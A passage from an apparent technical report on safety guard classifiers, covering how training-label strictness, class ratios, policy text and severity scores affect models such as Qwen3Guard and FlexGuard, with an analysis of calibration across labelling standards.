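The extra safe examples must also resemble the existing ones. Adding thousands of cake recipes changes the overall ratio but barely affects the score of the burglary question, because few recipes resemble it. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) illustrates this problem using SMOTE, which creates new examples of a rare class by interpolating between real ones. The standard formula for undoing a change in class ratio failed to make the model's probabilities more accurate, because the invented examples had changed what the class contained. If a developer only copies or drops examples at random, the formula is exact in theory, and multiplying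 the new odds by r recovers the original score. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes this kind of adjustment for decision trees and cites Elkan's 2001 formal derivation.

### When the effect fades

Neural networks don't always follow the formula. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while giving the two classes different weights in the loss, up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after many passes through the data, networks trained with very different weights classified about the same share of test images as dogs. A language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases behaved the same way.

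This is probably because a large network can eventually classify every training example correctly. Weights determine which mistakes matter most, so they have little influence when there are no mistakes left. But removing examples of one class still shifted the final predictions. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, restored some of the effect of the weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same early effect on images, and also that the weights clearly influenced the results with L2 regularisation.

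Copying an example has much the same effect as giving it more weight, so a developer who wants a lasting difference should probably drop examples of one class instead. The difference may fade less in guard models such as the Aegis pair, which trained for only three passes over the data, but it is still worth checking that the strict and lenient models behave differently on borderline items.

### How Qwen3Guard finds controversial items

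Qwen3Guard models sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe. The Qwen team had about 1.19 million training samples, but few were labelled controversial. In early experiments, using a training set with twice as many safe examples, rather than a balanced one, led the model to label some borderline test items safe instead of unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a procedure that uses this effect to find more controversial samples.

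1. They split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. They trained a strict and a loose model on half A, with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, and used a validation set to choose the ratios.
3. They ran both models on half B. If the models' predictions conflicted, the item became "controversial".
4. They trained another strict and loose pair on half B and used it to label half A.
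5. They split the data again and used models trained on one part to correct labels in the other, with the larger Qwen3-32B as a teacher.

Splitting the data keeps a model from judging items whose labels it has memorised. If a model had seen the burglary question labelled "unsafe" during training, it might repeat that label whatever the ratio.

The team's description contradicts itself at the second step. They first write that more safe examples make a model permissive. They then say the strict model has extra safe examples and the loose model has extra unsafe ones, and conclude that the strict model "tends to predict Unsafe". The formula supports their first statement, so they probably swapped the two recipes when writing the report. The mistake wouldn't affect the controversial labels, which depend on whether the two models disagree, not on which one is called strict. But a developer who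 followed the recipe as written would get a "strict" model that is more lenient than the "loose" one.

The formula also shows which items should become controversial. If one model trains on doubled safe examples and the other on doubled unsafe examples, they give conflicting labels to items that would score between 1/3 and 2/3 on the original data. In the 40/35/25 mixture, low items score 0.40 and become controversial, while moderate items score 0.75 and stay unsafe. With fourfold changes, the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.8 and includes both tiers. The size of the controversial class therefore depends on the ratios the developer chooses, and the class includes any item with an uncertain score, not only those on which safety policies differ.

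Some conflicts will also be due to chance. Among Byrd and Lipton's networks that differed only in their random starting point, an average of 78% agreed on the label of a test image. A difference in ratio can only produce items that the strict model flags and the loose model passes. Items that only the loose model flags must have another cause, so a developer could count them to estimate how common chance conflicts are. A large number would suggest that many of the other conflicts are also due to chance.

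### What the third label gains

Qwen3Guard's strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. To test whether the "controversial" label helps, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter version with and without it. The table gives F1 scores on seven sets of prompts, along with their simple averages. These scores predate the label correction in the last step.

| Prompt benchmark | No third label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
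|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

The modes capture a real difference between benchmarks. Loose mode gains 10 points on OpenAI Moderation, whose labels are permissive, and loses almost 11 on Aegis, whose labels are strict. But on average, neither mode beats the model without a third label. Choosing the better mode for each benchmark raises the average to 89.4.

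The Qwen team's main results use whichever mode scores better on each benchmark, which inflates the model's average because the choice depends on the test scores. The largest Qwen3Guard model has a reported average of 90.0 on these prompts, ahead of 87.0 for a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. With a single mode for all seven benchmarks, it would average 86.2 in strict mode or 86.3 in loose mode, slightly behind the rival. A fairer comparison would choose the mode using separate labelled examples from each benchmark, and would let the rival adjust its decision cutoff in the same way. The two modes' scores differ so much on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis that this would probably lead to the same choices, but the rival's scores might also improve.

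The choice of mode matters much less for chatbot responses. On the seven response benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averages 82.2 without the third label, 83.1 in strict mode and 81.1 in loose mode. Picking the better mode for each benchmark gives 83.4, only 0.3 points more than always using strict mode.

This fits the team's observation that benchmarks disagree more about prompts than about responses. They suggest that some benchmarks allow a borderline prompt because the chatbot may still answer harmlessly, while others block it to be safe. The burglary question could lead to advice on locks or a plan for a break-in, so whether to allow it depends partly on how much one trusts the chatbot. Judging a response doesn't require guessing what the chatbot will say.

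Two modes also give an operator less control than an adjustable cutoff. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing system, criticises Qwen3Guard for this. It notes that Qwen3Guard writes its verdict as text that begins with "Safety:", so the probability of the first word doesn't measure harm. An operator who runs the model could in principle read the probabilities of the next word, but would have to test whether they rank borderline items usefully.

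### Varying strictness without teaching source cues

The Qwen team's procedure needs no new annotation, but it can find only the items that the existing labels leave in doubt. A developer who can pay for annotation can have data labelled to several standards directly. The main risk is using a different standard for each dataset, because an item's style would then indicate which standard was applied.

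Assigning the standard at random prevents this. Suppose the data consists of 600 forum posts and 600 chatbot prompts. If a random draw sends 300 of each to each standard, then

P(strict standard | x) = 1/2

for every text x, and style no longer helps the classifier predict the label on a borderline item. The developer can also train one model on the strict labels and another on the lenient ones. Because both models see the same mix of content, a consistent difference between them must come from the standards.

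Examples should be randomly assigned to the standards separately within each combination of topic, format and original dataset. With 20 examples about self-harm, tossing a coin for each one gives a split of 14 to 6 or worse about 12% of the time. Randomly assigning exactly ten to each standard avoids that. Annotators should also rotate between the standards, because otherwise differences between the two groups of annotators could be mistaken for effects of the instructions.

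Labelling some items under both standards makes better use of the budget. Suppose the strict standard flags half of all items, the lenient one flags a quarter, and the developer can afford 400 labels. If a different 200 items are labelled under each standard, the estimated gap of 25 percentage points has a standard error of 4.7 points. If the same 200 items are labelled under both, the standard error is 3.1 points. These shared items also serve as anchor items, which help separate mistakes from differences in strictness.

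Language models can supply many of these labels. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models as judges with a strict and then a lenient set of instructions. Between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts changed, depending on the model, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. The changes went in the right direction, but the share of verdicts that changed varied so much that the models evidently apply "lenient" differently. The models also changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of the items the researchers considered clear, so the effect wasn't confined to borderline items. People would still need to check a sample of the labels against the written standard. Alternatively, grading severity once, as Ding and colleagues do, gives a label at every level of strictness.

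Some guard models already train on partly randomised data. *LPG* (2026) describes one that receives a written list of policies with each item. The researchers drew a new list of 4 to 10 policies for each training example and shuffled it so that the model couldn't rely on a policy's position. In 30% of examples, they added one or two policies from other datasets. But the rest of each list came from the item's own dataset, so an item's style could still reveal much about the standard.

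Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, went further with images. They first randomised the order and names of the policies in the training prompts, which raised the average F1 of their larger model from 65.7 to 72.9. They also measured how often the model judged the same image correctly under both a policy that allowed it and one that blocked it. For unfamiliar policies, however, this score fell by 9.7 points.

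They then trained on matched pairs, each with one image and two policies that required opposite answers. Ordinary training on these pairs lowered average F1 to 59.2. F1 rose to 76.9 when they also penalised the model for not scoring the image clearly higher under the blocking policy than under the allowing one. The smaller model's F1 fell from 65.8 to 56.1 with ordinary training and rose to 66.7 with the penalty, only slightly above where it started. Items labelled under two standards may therefore need a training method that compares the two labels directly, and the benefit may depend on the model.

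The Qwen team generated matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, such as "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb", so that the model wouldn't treat a word like "make" as a sign of danger. A developer could add pairs like these to each group before drawing the standards, which would make it harder for the model to judge harm by wording alone.

Whatever the design, the developer should record which standard each label follows, who or what applied it, and which version of the instructions they used. Without that record, the result is another dataset that mixes standards without identifying which one each label follows.

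## Giving the classifier a policy, a source tag or a severity scale

If a developer has recorded which source supplied each label, the classifier can learn P(unsafe | x, k), the probability that source k would label item x unsafe, instead of one probability pooled across sources. The operator then chooses the standard after training. The developer can represent the source by a cutoff on a shared severity scale, a tag, a separate output layer or a written policy. These options differ most in how they handle a standard that no training source applied.

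### One severity scale with a cutoff for each source

The smooth curve used earlier for inconsistent annotators becomes a classifier of this kind once the source is known:

P(unsafe | x, k) = σ(a(s(x) − θ_k)).

A network estimates the severity s(x) from the text, and each source k has a single labelling cutoff, θ_k. Training fits the network, the cutoffs and the consistency parameter a to the labels jointly. This resembles the rater-severity models described earlier, except that the network can also score items nobody has labelled.

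Suppose training gives a = 4, with cutoffs of 0.5 for a strict source and 2.5 for a lenient one. An operator who wants the moderate standard, which neither source applied, can set the cutoff to 1.5.

| Severity | Strict source, θ = 0.5 | New standard, θ = 1.5 | Lenient source, θ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Moderate | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
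| High | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Extreme | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new cutoff works only if the network has learned to rank moderate items above low ones. Perfectly consistent sources would not teach it this ranking, because the strict source would flag both tiers and the lenient source would pass both. At a = 4, the lenient source provides a weak signal because it flags 12% of moderate items but only 0.2% of low ones. A third source with a cutoff between the other two would provide a much stronger signal.

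The network's severity scores can also wrongly depend on writing style. If all the forum posts come from one dataset, training can raise both their scores and that dataset's cutoff by one tier without changing how well the model fits the labels. Unless anchor items fix the scale, the operator's new cutoff would then be one tier too strict for users who write like forum posters.

*SafeAtlas-VL* uses a related design for its guard models. A small output layer computes one risk value for each item, and training fits four ordered cutoffs between the dataset's five levels, with no separate cutoffs for each source. The model converts the result into a score from 0 to 100. To check the scores, the researchers asked people to compare 600 pairs of items. When the scores were at least 50 points apart, people agreed with the model's order 96.6% of the time. When they were 5 to 15 points apart, people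 agreed on 52.5% of pairs and reversed the order on about 20%, so a small difference in score is weak evidence of which item is worse.

### Tags and separate output layers

A source tag is a marker, such as "source 3", that the developer adds to every item. The network can learn a different rule for each tag, so tags can also handle sources that define harm differently, which a single severity scale can't.

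The network may not use the tag, however. Suppose the strict dataset contains only forum posts and the lenient one only chatbot prompts. The network can then fit the labels using either the tag or the style of the text, since each identifies the dataset. If the operator later puts the strict tag on a chatbot prompt, the tag and the style conflict, and nothing in the training data determines which one the network will follow. Labelling some items in each style under both standards, as described earlier, prevents this.

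No published experiment seems to test a bare source tag on safety data. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) used a similar marker to tell a guard model whether to reason before giving its verdict. Each training example began with one of two markers, chosen at random, and the trained model performed well in both modes. A short prefix can therefore switch a guard model between two ways of responding, at least when the prefix is unrelated to the item's content.

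A separate output layer for each source builds the same choice into the network. The shared part of the network turns a text into a list of numbers h(x), and source k's layer computes

P(unsafe | x, k) = σ(w_k · h(x) + b_k).

If every source has the same weights w_k, the formula reduces to the shared scale, with w_k · h(x) equal to a common severity score multiplied by a, and the offset b_k equal to −aθ_k. Separate weights let the classifier represent disagreement between sources about what is harmful, but if h(x) has 4,096 numbers, each source needs 4,097 parameters instead of one cutoff.

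*SafeAtlas-VL* trained three such layers on one frozen network to imitate Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4. In the largest version, the layers matched 86.8%, 80.8% and 90.2% of those models' verdicts, respectively. One shared network can evidently support several standards, but this was an easy case because the network had already been trained on five-level labels computed from the same verdicts. The researchers also note that the three models may disagree partly because some are more capable than others.

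| Method | Differences it can represent | What a new standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| Shared severity, one cutoff per source | strictness only | a new cutoff |
| Source tag | strictness and definition | labelled examples to train a new tag |
| Separate output layer | any difference that the shared features capture | labelled examples to train a new layer |
| Written policy | anything the text can express | a new text |

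A written policy works only if the model has learned to apply rules it reads. If it has, a written policy seems the most flexible option, since the operator only has to write down the new rules.

### How a written policy can become a dataset tag

If every item in the strict dataset comes with one fixed page of guidelines and every item in the lenient dataset comes with another, the model can fit the labels by recognising the opening words of each page and ignoring the rules. The guidelines then work as a long source tag, and the model's response to a third page is unpredictable. Short questions like those Edman and colleagues wrote for their hate-speech datasets can also act as source tags when only one dataset uses a particular label name. If several datasets use the same name, the question leaves out any differences in how they define it.

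Paraphrasing the guidelines stops the model from relying on exact wording, but it could still learn that all the paraphrases of a strict guideline mean "strict". Changing the rules themselves demands more of the model. Suppose one version of a policy allows general information about burglary, another forbids it, and the label on a general question about burglary changes to match. If the two versions are otherwise identical, the model can predict the label only by using that rule.

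In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) varied the policy in two ways to train guard models that check the recorded actions of AI agents. In some examples, they changed a permission, condition, threshold or exception while keeping the record fixed. In others, they reordered the rules, renamed their identifiers or added rules that the agent had not broken, none of which should affect whether the agent complied. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a content-labelling model on contradictory policies. Both papers varied the policy so that memorising one version would not be enough.

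Models built to follow policies don't always use the policy text they receive. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced guard models for rules written by the user, and *LPG* reports two tests of the version with 8 billion parameters. In one, the researchers took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, which made "safe" the right answer. DynaGuard changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general language model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. However, this test favours models that tend to answer "safe", so the comparison makes Qwen3-4B look better than it is. Its F1 with the full policy and no reasoning was only 26.9.

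The researchers then reordered the rules, which shouldn't matter. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed between 77% and 78%.

### Tests on unfamiliar policies

Guard models that follow policies usually do best on policies like those they trained on. Feng and colleagues compared several models on their own test set and on DynaBench, the benchmark released with DynaGuard. The table gives each model's accuracy. Random guessing would score about 50% on either test.

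| Guard model | Feng and colleagues' test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 59.0% | 51.6% |
| DynaGuard, 4 billion | 67.3% | 74.2% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| AdaGuard, 4 billion | 89.3% | 71.8% |

AdaGuard started from Qwen3Guard, and its additional training raised accuracy on another team's benchmark by 20 points, so it must have learned something about following rules in general. But its accuracy is 17 points lower on that benchmark than on its own test, and the larger DynaGuard has a similar gap in the other direction.

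Qwen3Guard detected only 1.9% of the violations in DynaBench. DynaBench's training data contains no taxonomy of safety risks, so many of the benchmark's rules probably cover things that a safety classifier was never trained to detect. The low detection rate therefore doesn't mean that Qwen3Guard is lenient in the sense used so far.

The benefit of policy text can be narrow. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that added policies from the PolicyGuardBench training set to the data for a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model's score on the PolicyGuardBench test set rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on DynaBench and a third benchmark improved only slightly.

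Learning to reason before answering may help when a policy contradicts what the model learned in training. Sreedhar and colleagues tested this on CoSA, a set of unusual policies that may, for example, permit slurs in a game. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.822 before any safety training, 0.818 after ordinary training on WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and 0.882 after training on the same data with written reasoning. For images, however, Song and colleagues found that reasoning lowered performance. In the first stage of training, their larger model averaged an F1 of 64.0 when it learned to reason first and 72.9 when it learned to answer directly.

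Song and colleagues' benchmark also shows why F1 alone can't establish that a model follows a policy. It pairs each of 265 images with an average of about 7.5 policy prompts, and nearly every image is allowed under some and blocked under others. GuardReasoner-VL with 3 billion parameters had an F1 of 59.2, but when one policy allowed an image and another blocked it, the model judged both cases correctly only 3.2% of the time, so it was mostly giving each image the same verdict whatever the policy. Gemini 3 Flash judged both cases correctly 50.6% of the time, and Song and colleagues' larger model 72.1%. The larger model's F1 still fell from 86.8 on the kinds of policy it had trained on to 67.0 on new ones, while people scored about 90 on both.

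Low scores on an unfamiliar policy don't always mean that training did harm. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* describes severe losses at its two most permissive levels after training at the strictest. But at level two, the untrained model's F1 was already only 20.6, and training lowered it to 19.2. At level one, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 40.7%. Both declines are much smaller than the gap between these scores and the trained model's 84.4 at level five.

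Policy text affects how strictly a general model judges real posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models increasingly detailed versions of the social network Bluesky's policy. Given only the label names and definitions, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. For the best model, examples of earlier decisions worked about as well as rules (F1 of 0.59 against 0.60) but cost about three times as much.

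Llama Guard did much worse than the general model it was built from, with an F1 of 0.14 against 0.44, and adding the full policy text didn't close the gap. These scores come from 1,000 random posts, only 27 of which people judged unsafe, so small differences between models mean little. But a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance, and it is consistent with DynaBench's evidence that training on a fixed taxonomy can leave a model poor at applying other rules.

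### FlexBench: one set of items under three standards

Most of these tests change what a policy covers as well as how strict it is. FlexBench, the benchmark by Ding and colleagues that supplied the five severity tiers used throughout this report, changes only the cutoff. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses from public safety datasets. Each half has 1,000 benign items and 250 in each of the low, moderate, high and extreme tiers. The items cover seven kinds of risk, including violence, privacy and jailbreak attempts.

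A language model first labelled each item with a category and tier, and one of five trained annotators checked and corrected the labels. A different annotator reviewed the item in a second round, and a senior annotator settled any disagreement. This took about a quarter as long as labelling from scratch would have.

Grading each item once for severity gives labels for strict, moderate and loose regimes, with cutoffs at low, moderate and high severity respectively. All three regimes label the same text, so a difference between them can't be due to topic or style.

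### How FlexGuard learns to score severity

FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues' guard model, gives each item a risk category and a severity score from 0 to 100. They built it from Qwen3-8B, a general language model, in four steps.

1. **Scoring.** Another language model acted as a judge. It read the training prompts and responses from two public datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, and scored each one against a written rubric that assigns 20 points of the scale to each tier. The researchers then adjusted the scores to agree with the datasets' original labels.
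2. **Supervised training.** Qwen3-8B learned to reproduce the judge's reasoning, category and adjusted score.
3. **Reinforcement training.** The model produced several answers for each item, and training favoured those with higher rewards. A correct category earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. For a target score r and a predicted score r̂, the model also earned 2 − 4|r̂ − r| / E, where E is the largest error possible for that target.
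4. **Choosing a cutoff.** The operator uses the rubric's own boundaries, 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose, or finds the cutoff that gives the highest F1 on a small labelled sample.

For example, if the target is 58 and the model outputs 70 with the right category, E is 58 and the reward is 1 + 2 − 4 × 12/58, or about 2.17 out of a possible 3.

The table compares F1 on prompts. For every guard model, the researchers tuned a cutoff for each regime on separate labelled data, except in the row for FlexGuard's rubric cutoffs. They gave GPT-5 written instructions for each regime instead of a tuned cutoff.

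| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.67 | 54.00 | 56.63 |
| WildGuard | 78.76 | 74.41 | 59.20 |
| BingoGuard | 81.83 | 72.53 | 68.31 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 |
| GPT-5 | 70.95 | 77.56 | 71.29 |
| FlexGuard, rubric cutoffs | 80.63 | 83.60 | 76.63 |
| FlexGuard, tuned cutoffs | 83.99 | 83.08 | 78.26 |

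Ding and colleagues emphasise how much the other models' scores vary. Qwen3Guard falls from 83.01 in the strict regime to 67.06 in the loose one, a relative drop of 19.2%, while FlexGuard with tuned cutoffs falls by only 6.8%. FlexGuard's lead is smaller on responses, where it averages 80.29 across the regimes and GPT-5 averages 77.43. This is a relative lead of 3.7%, although Ding and colleagues give it as 9.64% in the text of their paper.

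Most of FlexGuard's advantage seems to come from the graded scores. In the comparison described earlier, replacing yes-or-no labels with graded scores raised average F1 on prompts from 64.31 to 77.85. Reinforcement training brought the average to 81.78 when the reward included the severity score, but it fell to 69.69 when the reward depended on the category alone.

The gain from graded scores could be smaller than this comparison suggests, because the yes-or-no version may be an unusually weak baseline. WildGuard, trained on yes-or-no labels from one of the same two datasets, averages 70.79.

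BingoGuard also grades severity, but Ding and colleagues note that it and similar models assign a level only after classifying an item as unsafe. An operator can make such a model more lenient by allowing items at the lowest levels. Making it stricter is harder, because items classified as safe have no grades to separate mild content from harmless content. FlexGuard avoids this problem by scoring every item.

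### What the FlexBench comparison can show

F1 depends on the share of items that are unsafe, which is 50% of the benchmark in the strict regime, 37.5% in the moderate one and 25% in the loose one. A classifier that catches the same share of unsafe items and wrongly flags the same share of safe ones in every regime will therefore have a lower F1 in the loose regime.

| | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
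|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 27% | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3Guard, as measured | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The 90% and 27% are invented, and Qwen3Guard's real rates may be quite different. But a classifier that is equally good at all three standards could produce almost the same scores as Qwen3Guard, so the 19.2% drop isn't evidence that Qwen3Guard handles the loose standard worse. Reporting the two error rates for each standard would show whether it does.

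Comparing models within one regime avoids this problem. In the loose regime, FlexGuard is 11 points ahead of Qwen3Guard on the same items with the same labels. GPT-5 scores lowest in the strict regime, where a high F1 is easiest to get, so its low score there probably reflects a real weakness.

Some of the tuned cutoffs are also poor choices. Llama Guard 3's strict score of 66.67 is exactly what flagging everything would give. It scores 48.28 without tuning, so the tuned cutoff apparently raised the score by no longer separating safe from unsafe content. Tuning lowered some other models' scores. BingoGuard scores 79.07 on moderate prompts with its ordinary verdicts but 72.53 with a tuned cutoff, which makes FlexGuard's lead look like 11 points instead of 4. WildGuard scores 77.54 on moderate responses without tuning and 54.55 with it, so its low tuned scores on responses, mentioned earlier,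 exaggerate its weakness.

FlexGuard has a further advantage on FlexBench, because the rubrics used to produce its training scores also guided the benchmark's labelling. On public benchmarks with their original labels, it averages about 84 on prompts, level with BingoGuard and with Qwen3Guard in loose mode. On responses it averages 88.3, less than one point ahead of Qwen3Guard. The FlexBench results are good evidence that graded labels let one model work at several cutoffs on the rubric's scale, but weaker evidence of how well the model would follow a scale written by someone else.

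### How source strictness returns through the scores

FlexGuard's training was meant to replace each dataset's yes-or-no standard with a common severity scale, but the adjustment in the scoring step brings the old standards back. If the judge gives an item the score r′, the adjusted score is

- 0.4 r′ if the source labelled the item safe
- 40 + 0.6 r′ if the source labelled it unsafe.

| Judge's score | Adjusted, source said safe | Adjusted, source said unsafe |
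|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 46 |
| 30 | 12 | 58 |
| 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 70 | 28 | 82 |
| 90 | 36 | 94 |

The judge's score of 30 puts the question about whether burglars avoid houses with dogs in the low tier. Under the rubric's cutoffs, the strict regime should flag it and the other two should pass it. If a lenient source labelled it safe, its score becomes 12 and it passes even in the strict regime. If a strict source labelled it unsafe, its score becomes 58 and the moderate regime flags it too. Two copies of the same question can therefore end up 46 points apart because their sources used different cutoffs.

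Every item that a source labelled unsafe scores 40 or above, and every item it labelled safe scores below 40, unless the judge gave that item the maximum score of 100. Apart from that exception, the "moderate" cutoff of 40 reproduces the original labels in the training data, whatever standard the Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix annotators applied.

Reinforcement training makes the conflict worse. Suppose half the near-copies of the burglars-and-dogs question have a target of 12 and half have 58. The reward falls linearly with the prediction's distance from the target, so the best prediction is always one of the two targets. Because the formula divides each error by the largest error possible for that target, 58 becomes the better answer once about 40% of the copies are labelled unsafe. Training then rewards the model for scoring the question near the top of the moderate tier, although the judge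 put it in the low tier.

The adjustment corrects some of the judge's mistakes. On 1,000 items that people graded from scratch, it raised the judge's agreement with the human grades from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on responses. A developer could keep this benefit by treating each label as a limit on severity. An "unsafe" label from a strict source, whose cutoff is the low tier, means only that the score should be at least 20, and a "safe" label from a lenient source, whose cutoff is the high tier, means only that it should be below 60. A judge's score of 30 fits both labels and would stay at 30. If the lenient source had labelled the item "unsafe", the score would have to rise to at least 60, or a person could check whether the judge or the source was wrong. The developer would need to estimate each source's cutoff, and no published experiment seems to have compared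 this method with FlexGuard's fixed ranges.

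## Calibration and cutoffs at deployment

An operator may want to read a classifier's score as a probability, so that about 70 of every 100 items scored 0.7 are unsafe. A classifier whose scores work this way is calibrated. The count depends on who decides what is unsafe, however, so calibration always refers to a particular standard. A classifier is calibrated under standard k if

P(unsafe under standard k | score = p) = p

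for every score p that it gives.

The pooled classifier in the 40/35/25 example gives low-severity items a score of 0.40, and 40% of their labels in the pool are "unsafe". The score is therefore calibrated on the pool, but it is wrong for an operator who adopts any one of the three standards.

| Severity | Pooled score | Correct under strict | Correct under moderate | Correct under lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
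| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High or extreme | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a classifier's predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability it gives to the answer it chose. A score of 0.2, for example, means "safe" with a confidence of 0.8. They then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct:

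ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of items in bin m and N is the total. If a tenth of all items fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95, and 80% of those predictions are correct, the bin adds 0.1 × 0.15, or 1.5 percentage points.

With FlexBench's mix of items, half of which are benign, the pooled classifier has an ECE of zero when measured against the pool's own labels, but 10.6% against the strict standard, 8.1% against the moderate one and 14.4% against the lenient one.

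*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) similarly argues that a classifier that exactly reproduced the split of annotators' votes would look badly miscalibrated against majority labels, because its accuracy would be perfect but its confidence on disputed items would be below 1. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps ECE but compares the scores with labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes. This method suits a developer who wants to predict how people will vote, but an operator with one written policy needs labels that follow that policy.

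### The limit for two standards

Suppose one standard labels an item unsafe with probability 0.9 and another does so with probability 0.3. If the classifier gives the item a score of p, it misses the two correct values by |p − 0.9| and |p − 0.3|. The distances from p to two points can't add up to less than the distance between those points, so

|p − 0.9| + |p − 0.3| ≥ 0.6,

and the average miss is at least 0.3. Every score from 0.3 to 0.9 reaches this minimum. A score of 0.9 is exactly right for one standard and off by 0.6 for the other.

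More data or a larger network can't lower the limit, because a single number can't equal two different ones. The classifier has to produce a separate score for each standard.

If two standards are each applied with perfect consistency, an item they disagree on has a probability of 0 under one and 1 under the other. Any single prediction for that item is therefore off by at least 0.5 on average across the two standards. The strict and lenient standards in the example disagree on a quarter of all items, so the minimum average error over the whole dataset is 12.5%. The pooled classifier's errors of 10.6% and 14.4% average 12.5%, so it reaches this minimum.

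### How averages hide the problem

Expected calibration error (ECE) can be low even if every borderline score is wrong. If 10% of items are borderline and each of their scores is off by 0.3, they add at most 0.03 to the ECE.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin, for example if standard A is strict about violence and relaxed about drugs, while standard B is the reverse.

| Item | Score | Correct under A | Correct under B |
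|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Drugs | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the two kinds of item are equally common, 60% of the bin is unsafe under either standard. The ECE is zero under both, although every score is off by 0.3.

Sorting items by confidence also lets errors cancel, because "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts share the same bins. Suppose a bin holds 100 "unsafe" verdicts and 100 "safe" verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.9. If 80 of the "unsafe" verdicts and all the "safe" ones are correct, the bin is 90% correct and adds nothing to the ECE, even though the classifier is too strict. Calculating the error separately for each verdict would reveal this.

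*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) split the error by the true label instead. It tested models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, had an overall ECE of 0.37, but only 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, because it flagged 85% of the benign content. This split isn't a clean test of calibration, because a perfectly calibrated score of 0.75 would look too low on the items that turned out to be unsafe and too high on the others. But a gap this large does show which kind of mistake the model makes.

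### What measurements on guard models show

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured ECE for nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The table gives some of their results for prompts, in percent.

| Model | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | Aegis | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.9 | 14.5 | 33.4 | 20.5 |
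| Aegis, defensive | 30.2 | 20.5 | 16.4 | 8.0 |
| Aegis, permissive | 15.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| WildGuard | 33.8 | 19.8 | 12.0 | 19.7 |

Mismatched strictness would produce much of this pattern. OpenAI Moderation has permissive labels and the Aegis benchmark has strict ones. The defensive Aegis model, trained to treat "Needs Caution" as unsafe, has lower error than its permissive twin on the Aegis benchmark and higher error on OpenAI Moderation. Both models were trained on the same text, so the difference probably comes from the labels. WildGuard looks strict by the same comparison.

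However, Liu and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of strictness, and the benchmarks differ in many other ways. Llama Guard 3 missed 43% of the unsafe prompts in Aegis and wrongly flagged only 2% of the safe ones, as a lenient model would on a strict benchmark. But it also missed half of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, where the permissive Aegis model is better calibrated than the defensive one. Strict labels are therefore unlikely to explain all its misses.

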